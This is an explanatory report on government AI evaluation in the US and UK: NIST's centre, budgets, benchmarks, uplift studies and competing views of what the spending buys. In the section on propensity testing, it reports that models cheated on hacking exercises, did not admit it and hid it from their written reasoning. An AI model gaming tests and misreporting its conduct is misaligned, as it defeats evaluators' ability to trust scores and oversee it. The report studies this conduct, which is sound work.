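# Government-funded AI evaluation: commercial benchmarking or the measurement of catastrophic capabilities

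## What government AI evaluation is and who does it

Government AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems by public agencies, or by companies and universities that work with them, and the research that makes those tests trustworthy. In the United States, the civilian center of this work is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests the most advanced models. The Energy Department's laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA) also contribute, though the NSA's work is largely classified. Britain has its own body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

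These agencies test AI models for different reasons. A test score can help a government office decide which model to buy, or help officials judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. Both kinds of result are often percentage scores on a list of questions, and "AI measurement" in a budget can refer to either kind of test, so it takes some care to tell which one public money is funding.

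### Evaluations, benchmarks and what they measure

An evaluation is a planned test that yields evidence about what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give a model a flawed piece of browser software and see how far it gets toward breaking in. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that let testers compare systems. One CAISI benchmark consists of 30 advanced high-school math problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, and the score is the percentage answered correctly.

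Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, which explains their popularity. NIST's January 2026 draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every purpose. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft advises that they suit structured, stable tasks with checkable answers much better than tasks with a person in the loop.

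Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of people making claims about a model's mathematical reasoning when the benchmark recorded only its accuracy at answering math problems. A model can be accurate because it reasons well or because the problems were in its training data.

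CAISSI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a coding score can depend on the benchmark. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of 489 real software problems, it scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about six points. The gap was about 36 points on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. PortBench, which CAISSI wrote and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. Perhaps the public problems had leaked into GLM-5.2's training data, or perhaps porting a tool takes different skills from fixing a bug. Either way, the two percentages cannot both measure "coding ability." Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on NIST's draft after more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models, cited field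 reports of the same kind of gap between benchmark scores and results in actual use.

### One model, four tests

GPT-5.5 is a convenient specimen, because American and British government testers both examined it in 2026.

A company that wants help with its software cares about the 81.0% on SWE-Bench Verified and the 87.1% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored on the same problems. Both the seller and the customer welcome a high score on this kind of test. Government offices also buy AI, and NIST has announced that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement.

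Conformity assessment, by contrast, checks whether a product or process meets a written standard, as when a laboratory tests an electric kettle against a safety code. Someone assessing GPT-5.5 this way might never run the model. The assessor could instead check whether OpenAI had run the tests the standard requires and kept the records, and the result would be a pass or a fail. NIST has been helping to write a standard for AI testing, and its *Outline* sets out a "zero draft," a first version for others to work on. If a standard covers only how a developer tests, the developer could pass with a dangerous model.

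The third test measures a dangerous capability, one that could help cause mass harm, such as through a biological, chemical, nuclear or large cyber attack. To test whether GPT-5.5 could help with a chemical weapon, a tester might give it the questions in DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and are deliberately ambiguous, in that the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. On this benchmark, a higher score is a reason for worry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They mostly answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dual-use.

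Scale's research lead describes DualChem as a way to study the "uplift" a novice could get. Strictly, uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had, so measuring it requires human participants, not just a list of questions put to a model. A study might give one group of novices a search engine and a second group the search engine plus the model. If, hypothetically, 20 in 100 succeed in the first group and 35 in 100 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats such studies as a form of randomized controlled trial and draws on interviews with 16 practitioners to catalog what goes wrong in them. One obvious problem is that the baseline changes, since "the resources they already had" now include last year's models. CAISSI published a draft on the method, NIST's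 *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24, with comments open until February 22, 2027. Studies of uplift can have different purposes, though. In describing a joint project with the nonprofit OpenMined, NIST writes of "productivity uplift" among workers.

The last test measures propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it could act otherwise, rather than what it is able to do. UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 and four other models "capture-the-flag" exercises, hacking puzzles in which the solver earns points by breaking into a system, and watched for cheating. CyberScoop reported that all five models tried to cheat. They did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of it.

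CAISSI had given GPT-5.5 puzzles of the same type for another purpose, and the model scored 70.5% on the harder set. The same sort of task can therefore test capability, if the tester checks whether the model got the flag, or propensity, if the tester checks how it got the flag. The two are not independent, because a model that cheats to get the flag makes the capability score unreliable. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a tool that CAISSI built to search its old transcripts for such cheating.

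The version of a model that evaluators test also depends on the purpose of the test. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most the model could do, but used the public version when it tested the safeguards themselves.

### Why measurement is a public expense

A measurement agency lets people who do not trust each other agree on a measurement. NIST calibrates instruments, sells reference materials (samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment), keeps official time and accredits testing laboratories. NIST (2021) described its job in AI in similar terms, as researching metrics and methods, contributing to standards, and encouraging people to use them.

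Economists would class much of this work as a public good. Once a sound test method exists, anyone can use it without leaving less for others. A company that paid to develop the method could not easily charge everyone who benefited, so companies on their own will fund less of this work than they would collectively want. A study published in January by NIST (2026) opens with the "multiple calls" for investment in AI standards and lists testing methods and metrics among the areas of urgent need.

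It is also hard to hire a neutral scorer privately, because a tester hired by a developer depends on that developer for access and for the next contract. Somebody must also keep the questions secret, since models learn tests that circulate widely. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gives this as the reason for governments to have their own tests. GLM-5.2 illustrates the value of an outside check. Its developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a benchmark CAISI had built itself. CAISI had first reproduced two of the developer's other published scores to make sure its own set-up was not at fault.

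This argument has limits. CAISI is an American agency charged with promoting American technology, and in this case it was evaluating a Chinese competitor's work. Private companies also do testing, including Scale, which sells it to companies and governments. But the case for public money is if anything stronger for risk tests than for product tests, because a buyer will pay something for a coding score, while the potential victims of a chemical attack are not party to any purchase.

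### The bodies that do the work

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) runs the agency's long-standing technology evaluations. Their classic form is the common task method, in which researchers organize their work around a shared data set, a shared score and a neutral scorer. A program that NIST launched in July 2026 follows the pattern. As PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes it, the program, AITE, keeps its test data hidden from the models beforehand and begins with large vision-language models, which handle images along with text. In August the agency followed with a draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on how to test AI across fields whose requirements differ. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

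CAISSI is the part of NIST that deals with frontier developers. Its own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in government. The center signs voluntary agreements with companies and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with Chinese ones, writes guidance such as the drafts on benchmarks and uplift, and chairs TRAINS, a taskforce of federal agencies on AI and national security.

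Some of the Energy Department's national laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons, so they employ people who can judge whether a model's answer about such a weapon is correct. CAISI is to develop methods and conduct evaluations with the department, among other agencies. The laboratories' best-known AI program, the Genesis Mission, is instead meant to speed up scientific discovery with AI by joining the laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

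The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, got its formal role in AI evaluation on June 2, 2026, through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order called for a classified process to benchmark the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models," and developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release those models to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading these provisions as a licensing requirement. By August, a top official said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The process may be less voluntary in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble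 to slow down AI*, reports without naming sources that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It studies what models tend to do as well as what they can do. It also develops Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which CAISI used for some of its tests of GLM-5.2. The two institutes have run a joint exercise, and both take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testers. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which a language model often does the grading.

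### The names of the American center

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on June 3, 2025. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that a year later NIST turned the related AI Safety Institute Consortium into the NIST AI Consortium, with a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

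The center got its present name in the autumn of 2026. On September 29 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which made "super intelligence" the federal term for AI. By mid-October the NSA (2026) was using the center's new name in a press release that also named the NSA's own Super Intelligence Security Center. The center's list of tasks barely changed, with "SI" replacing "AI" and "NIST staff" replacing references to ITL.

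The new term, "super intelligence", does not imply that a system surpasses human beings. The order gives it the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in the US Code (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order covers websites, letters, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Trump also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), but existing legal definitions stand for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Agencies still use both terms. This report uses "AI" except in official names, titles and quotations.

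### What is in dispute

People who follow this spending hold four main views about what it buys. The first is that the money mainly serves industry, whose products need standards, comparisons and buyers' confidence. The second is that commercial measurement lays the groundwork for risk testing, because both use the same methods and skilled staff. The third is that security testing by CAISI, its partner agencies and the NSA already measures catastrophic capabilities. The fourth is that risk measurement needs its own institute, as in Britain.

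Much of the disagreement turns on five questions of fact:

- Do NIST's programs on generative AI measure anything dangerous?
- Do methods that work for ordinary benchmarks also work for dangerous capabilities and propensities?
- Can the same public software serve both product testing and risk testing?
- Do public evaluations speed up AI capabilities by giving developers a target to train toward?
- Can classified testing produce a science of evaluation if outsiders cannot check the results?

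## The view that the money mainly serves industry

This view is a reading of official documents and has no obvious spokesman. People can hold it as a complaint or as praise. A critic may think that a government worried about nerve agents should not spend its testing money on helping companies sell software. An admirer can answer that NIST exists to help companies. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) quotes the agency's mission as "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness." Both would cite much the same evidence, starting with the budget.

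### What Congress gave NIST

Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The President signed the act on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The total was $690 million higher than the year before, but almost none of the increase went to NIST's scientists. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a March presentation by two NIST officials, attributes $663.2 million of the total to earmarks, which are funds that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects. Funding for NIST's laboratory programs, which include its AI work, fell by $13.25 million to $843.9 million.

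The AI amounts come from an explanatory statement that accompanied the act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" for the center now called CAISI. A clause of the bill in the Congressional Record (2026) gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a conference committee's joint statement, which agencies normally follow.

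The most Congress set aside for the American center that tests frontier AI was about half of one percent of NIST's budget, and the earmarks came to 66 times that amount.

The table lists the main budget lines in millions of dollars. The AI figures come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and the rest come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June update of the same presentation.

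| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| *of which AI* | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | – |
| Help for small and medium-sized manufacturers | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0.0 | 175.0 |
| Manufacturing institutes | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Facilities | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
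| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

### What the administration wants for 2027

The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the laboratory programs by $114.7 million. Quantum science would fall from $90.0 million to $62.0 million, and biotechnology from $57.4 million to $38.0 million. Fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, would lose nearly $49 million. AI is the only program that would get an increase, and all of it would go to CAISSI.

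NIST says the new money is meant to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors." This commercial purpose strongly supports the view that the money mainly serves industry. NIST's next sentence is more mixed. It describes testing meant to help in "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems," including work on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological threats, as well as the analysis of Chinese models and of AI progress around the world.

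NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems to identify their "performance capabilities, vulnerabilities, and national security threats." The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values." The $11 million covers both product performance and mass-harm testing, and NIST does not say how much would go to each.

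The hiring plan is more informative. NIST wants 34 new positions, including five AI evaluations scientists, five AI research scientists, two senior "cyber offense" specialists and two physical scientists. Only one is a standards job, and NIST would presumably want more if the money were mainly for writing product standards. About $5.1 million of the increase would pay for staff, and roughly the same amount would go to outside research contracts and services, so some of the money would reach private firms or universities directly.

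NIST will judge the results by counting published reports on frontier models. With the increase, it expects to publish eight in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. A report on a Chinese model's coding skill counts the same as a report on whether a model can help design a pathogen, and a finding too sensitive to publish does not count at all. The target therefore somewhat favors public comparisons of products over the most worrying kind of test.

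### Ten, eleven, twenty-seven or twenty-eight

The official figures for CAISI's budget differ slightly. Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2026. NIST's submission adds $16 million to an "existing base" of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal show the center's budget rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

Figures from the House Science Committee explain the last difference. NIST's whole AI line would grow by $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million is new money for CAISSI and $0.947 million is an adjustment to the base, mostly for pay, benefits and prices. Gates and Szakal evidently attributed the full $17.0 million to the center.

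The gap between $10 million and $11 million is harder to account for, and NIST's justification of the increase does not explain it. "Base" may have its usual budget meaning here of last year's amount plus adjustments, since adding the $0.947 million adjustment to $10 million gives almost exactly $11 million. But that adjustment covers all 93 of NIST's AI positions, and there is no obvious reason to assign all of it to one center. Or NIST may have added to the center's budget from its other AI funds. It put its AI line for 2026 at $56.0 million, $1 million above the floor that Congress had set. That $1 million is trivial by federal standards, but it is a tenth of what Congress allowed the center.

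### Where the 2027 money stands

Congress has not settled the 2027 figures. The House bill would give the laboratory programs slightly less than the administration requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut from 2026 at $119 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on November 12, with $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November 19 analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, reports that negotiations are continuing and that a stopgap law funds the government until December 11. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so CAISSI is still waiting for its increase.

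The Senate's reasons are commercial too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies "to enhance American competitiveness." *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the bill by the committee's Republicans, justifies NIST's $1.1 billion by the need to stay at the forefront of AI, quantum science and advanced manufacturing.

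A separate bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put CAISSI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. It would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and dropping "Standards" would be odd if the center's main purpose were to set standards for industry.

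### The mandate, line by line

The center's mandate consists of six tasks and an opening sentence, in which NIST makes the center "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems. This wording gives real support to the view that the money mainly serves industry, because an inspection agency would not usually describe itself as the point of contact for the businesses it inspects. The center has no stated role as an inspector or as the public's point of contact.

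The first task is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. This is the kind of work NIST typically does. A company may ignore a voluntary standard, although customers and insurers may later insist on it.

The second task, which covers the voluntary agreements and the national security evaluations, is the strongest evidence against the view. The center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." These areas involve dangerous capabilities, and a test of whether a model helps with nerve agents has little value as marketing. The word "demonstrable" narrows the task, since it favors harms that testers can already show over harms that might come with later models. The list omits nuclear weapons, but "such as" leaves room for them.

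Under the third and fourth tasks, the center assesses how American and adversary systems compare, how widely people are adopting foreign systems and how the international competition stands. It also looks for security holes, backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. NIST applies that last phrase, which seems to describe a propensity test, only to foreign models, and no task in the mandate directs the center to find out whether an American model deceives its users or testers. Work on Chinese models also has a commercial use, because an American company can show an unflattering government report to a customer who is considering a cheaper Chinese model.

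The fifth task is to develop and run evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Most of these partners work on security, and none is a trade body.

The sixth is the most openly commercial. The center is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments," and to help ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards. A risk-testing body might have reason to welcome a foreign rule that required more risk testing, but CAISI's instructions favor resisting such a rule, at least where officials judge it burdensome.

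The mandate mixes commercial and security work without ranking them. In a March presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) came closer to ranking them by listing five "focus areas" for the center. The first is to support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy, and the second is to shape international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI. The remaining three are tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Chemical and biological weapons are not among the five, but a few slides later the presentation lists tests for "dual-use capabilities in cyber, chemical, and biological domains" as one of the center's four lines of testing. The other three cover general capabilities (such as mathematics and software engineering), Chinese models, and the security of AI agents against attack.

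### What the AI Action Plan asks of NIST

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommends more than 90 federal actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. NIST picked out ten of these in its March presentation and sorted them into research, guidelines and work with outside groups.

Only one of the ten items, to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations," is explicitly about national security testing. A second, to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, could serve any purpose. Under two others, NIST is to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and consider turning its deepfake-detection program into a formal guideline. NIST is also to help write security standards for AI data centers, remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework,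 and publish guidelines for federal agencies to run their own evaluations. Under the last three, NIST is to bring people together for twice-yearly meetings on evaluation methods, for the AI consortium, and for efforts in particular sectors of the economy.

The sector work is the strongest part of the industry case because its declared goal is adoption. The plan calls for national standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, and for measuring "how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks in those domains." NIST began with manufacturing and cybersecurity, and in March it was designing pilot projects intended to bring "substantial productivity increases" to American firms in both fields. It also organized roundtables with the White House science office on what holds back adoption in healthcare, finance and education. These were meant to produce a roadmap of CAISI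 evaluation projects "to lower barriers."

A hospital might hesitate to buy an AI system that summarizes patient records because nobody can say how often it leaves out an allergy. A sound test of omissions would let good vendors prove their quality, help the hospital buy, and protect patients. But it would measure ordinary product quality and add nothing to what the government knows about pandemics.

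The list shows that the White House gave NIST many jobs under the heading of AI evaluation, and that most of them would make sense even if no AI system could ever help to cause mass harm. Counting items has limits, though, because NIST chose which ten to show, and the one instruction to build national security evaluations could need more staff than the other nine combined.

### How a "zero draft" becomes a standard

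Standards are NIST's oldest service to industry, and the agency has been trying to speed up their development for AI. Companies, universities and other groups write most standards by consensus in private bodies, and the slowest part is often producing a first draft to debate. Under its "zero drafts" project, NIST collects comments and writes that first draft itself. The project began with two topics, AI testing and the documentation of AI models and data sets. By March 2026 NIST had released outlines of both for comment. It planned to publish full drafts and then work with outside groups to submit them to standards bodies.

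After that, NIST no longer controls the text. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, the members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and the American member is ANSI, a private nonprofit. American experts would first have to agree to put the draft forward. The members would then vote on whether to take it up, an international working group would revise it, and the members would comment and vote again before publication. ISO says the process usually takes about three years. A good first draft saves some of that time and gives its drafters an advantage, since people who join later tend to edit the existing text.

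An interoperability standard makes products from different companies work together. If every developer documented its models in the same format, a bank could compare ten models without learning ten formats, and a small developer could sell to the bank without learning the bank's own format. A conformity standard lets a seller prove once that its product meets a set of requirements. A company that sells in twelve countries, each with its own required test, must pay for twelve tests. If all twelve countries accept one standard, the company can pay for one test and use the same certificate in all of them.

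International standards can also restrain regulators. Under World Trade Organization rules, member governments must base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, with some exceptions. A testing standard that started as a NIST draft could therefore limit what a foreign government demands of American developers. This connects the standards work directly to the sixth task in CAISI's mandate, and is probably why NIST files the zero drafts under the Action Plan's instruction to "vigorously advocate" in standards bodies for approaches that promote innovation.

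A testing standard would also help against catastrophic risk if it required developers of the most capable models to test whether those models can help someone make biological weapons, because the certificate would then give some indication of how dangerous a model is. Large developers have the staff to sit on standards committees for three years, and they would probably prefer a standard that covers only procedure, although some already run biological tests and might want their competitors to bear the same cost.

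### The consortium

The last argument for this view is the membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the Biden administration launched in February 2024. It started with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Microsoft and other large developers alongside universities, nonprofits and state governments. By March 2026 it had more than 290.

An organization joins the consortium by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment, data or knowledge. By law the laboratory may not give its partner money under such an agreement, so the consortium does not subsidize its members. Members do get an early view of NIST's thinking, a chance to comment, and contact with the officials who write the guidelines. These benefits have some value to a company whose products the guidelines will describe.

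The total of 290 doesn't show who the members are, because a hospital that buys AI, a company that sells it and a civil-liberties group each count once. NIST names seven of the organizations that have agreements with CAISSI to share benchmarks or data. Four are nonprofits (METR, RAND, SecureBio and the Center for Strategic and International Studies), two are universities (Carnegie Mellon and Illinois), and one, Scale AI, is a company. METR tests whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio works on preventing engineered pandemics. NIST chose which organizations to name, so the seven can't be treated as a representative sample. But an agency interested only in sales would have little reason to seek out SecureBio.

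In March NIST listed a "re-envisioned" consortium as upcoming. In June it opened the new version to new members as the NIST AI Consortium, without "Safety" in the name. The Action Plan had already described the consortium's purpose as finding techniques and metrics "to promote the development of AI."

### How much the documents can prove

Much of this evidence consists of wording that budget officials chose to persuade the White House and Congress. NIST describes nearly everything it does in the language of competitiveness. It credits its quantum research with "catalyzing the growth of U.S. businesses" in the same submission that proposes cutting quantum research by 31%. A year earlier, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* referred to "U.S. dominance in AI technologies" while the administration requested no program increase for anything at NIST. An official who wanted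 to test models for chemical weapons help in 2026 would also have had good reason to put "dominance" in the request. If the commercial phrases appear whether a program grows or shrinks, and whatever it does, they are poor evidence of what the money buys.

The amounts are better evidence, though they give only a rough upper limit. Assuming that all of CAISSI's spending goes to measuring dangerous capabilities is far too generous, since it also works on mathematics benchmarks and Chinese propaganda. Even so, that spending would be $11 million in 2026, a fifth of NIST's AI line, and $27 million or $28 million in the 2027 request, which is 37% or 38%. The other $45 million or so goes to the rest of NIST's AI work, including ITL's evaluation programs, GenAI and ARIA. Unless those programs also measure dangerous capabilities, most of NIST's AI money serves other purposes, and "mainly" is fair.

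The same calculation also weakens the view, because the part of the budget outside CAISI would stay almost flat. Only CAISI would grow, and its mandate names biological and chemical weapons, while its hiring plan favors testers over standards writers. NIST's budget also leaves out what other agencies spend, so it can't establish what government funding as a whole mainly serves. The salary of an Energy Department scientist who checks a model's answer about a weapon appears in that department's accounts, and the NSA's spending on such tests is not public.

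Membership is weaker evidence for this view than the budget is, because a long list of members is equally compatible with industry capture and with an agency that invites everybody and then makes its own decisions. Better evidence that companies steer the work would be a test that NIST softened after members objected, or a guideline that repeats a developer's text.

Even if all of these objections are correct, funding for measuring dangerous capabilities is still unprotected. Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI research in 2026 but only a maximum for CAISI, and it reserved none of the center's money for dangerous capabilities. The 2027 request puts performance, vulnerabilities and national security threats into a single $11 million item. If a Chinese company releases an impressive model in a busy month, a manager can move staff from a biology test to a product comparison without any change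 showing in the budget.

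## The view that commercial measurement prepares the way for risk testing

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk are content for NIST to spend most of its AI money on ordinary measurement. They expect that work to produce the skilled people, sound methods and cooperation from companies that risk testing will need. They mostly make the case in short, polite letters to Congress, so a reader has to piece the argument together.

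### The funding letters

Robusto (2025) gave the fullest version of this view in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Robusto argued that NIST does foundational work, such as developing test methods, that no single company has reason to do alone, and that this work would help the country both use AI and limit its risks. Robusto's model was the internet, where commerce followed after public agencies built the early networks and protocols. The comparison is a little awkward, because the internet went from public research to commercial use, while risk testing would have to grow out of commercial testing.

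ARI has also organized letters to the congressional committees that set NIST's budget. In May 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and 23 other signers, including Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, wrote that more money for NIST's AI work would "help build a foundation for helping to prevent misuse." In an April 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 others left out that phrase and instead asked for money to "support American innovation and competitiveness." Both letters call test methods "prerequisites" for governing AI and mention measuring its potential risks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a software trade association both signed the second letter. The signers were probably adapting to an administration that had dropped "safety" from the name of NIST's AI center.

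Supporters often talk about growth. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying that the 2026 spending bill "plants a seed that will grow a forest." The Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) collects endorsements of a bill to put the center into law and set up AI testbeds. In one, Austin Carson, who runs the group SeedAI, predicts that the resulting ties between government, industry and researchers "will compound over decades."

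Step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Risk testing needs skilled testers, secure computers, sound methods, cooperative companies and a stable budget, and these take years to build.
2. Ordinary measurement of AI products builds them too.
3. Congress and industry will pay for ordinary measurement more readily than for risk testing.
4. Moving staff and methods to risk testing later costs less than starting from nothing.
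5. When the need arises, somebody will actually move them.

On this view, money spent on ordinary measurement now makes risk testing possible later. The letters discuss at length what NIST could build but barely address who would redirect it to risk testing.

### Trained staff and secure computing

Someone who can run a coding benchmark already has many of the skills needed to run a hacking test. Both jobs involve giving a model tools, keeping logs, noticing when the model has cheated and knowing how many runs are enough. The argument holds only if these shared skills are a large part of what risk testing requires. That is plausible for cyberattacks but much less plausible for nerve agents, where the shortage is of chemists with security clearances.

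Secure computing is harder to develop through commercial work. Ordinary testing gives an agency practice at keeping questions secret, as in NIST's AITE program. But keeping a weapons question from a foreign intelligence service requires far more security than keeping a set of pictures out of a company's training data.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors for the government's classified cyber benchmarks, partly because these centers already have the secure facilities and technical staff under Defense Department contracts. If the proposal is sound, the government could get at least some of its risk testing without relying on commercial measurement.

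Commercial measurement will have failed to prepare the way for risk testing if, a few years from now, the people who compared products are still doing that and none of them run dangerous-capability tests.

### Statistical and validity methods

When a test uses a sample of questions, the tester cannot be sure how much the score would change with different questions or a second run, or whether it measures what its name suggests. These problems affect chemistry scores as well as math scores, so an agency can work on them using harmless math questions. It can then publish everything, which it could not do with questions about pathogens.

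The methods have to still work when the tester wants to know something different. A buyer usually cares about the average result, while a risk tester may care about the worst one. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for a dangerous recipe. That average is excellent, but someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. NIST's guidance on statistics and validity would be a poor foundation for risk testing if it helped only with averages. It would be a clear sign of failure if a test followed all the guidance and gave a reassuring result about a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

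### Working relations with companies

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, is a good example of this route working. Scale AI got to know the center soon after the government set it up, and the two announced a research agreement in February 2025. According to FedScoop, Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale knew how to write tests, the government knew more about the risks, and about 20 months later they had a test of a dangerous capability.

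Scale is an easy partner, though, because it sells evaluations and can offer to build more. Developers have more to lose, since a result could embarrass them or delay a product. The route from commercial measurement to risk testing depends on their continuing to cooperate anyway. The center's test of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's safeguards switched off is some evidence that they will. It would be a bad sign if a developer sent models for comparison with Chinese rivals but withheld the versions without safeguards, or insisted on approving what the center published. A center that depends on good relations with developers might also avoid such disputes by not asking for those versions or for the freedom to publish without approval.

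### Political durability

A body that industry finds useful has supporters in both parties, so it may outlast the administration that created it. The center has already survived one change of administration. When the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, Brad Carson called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name," in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's group, ARI, had lobbied for the center's funding and had reason to describe the change favorably, but the center did continue to test frontier models.

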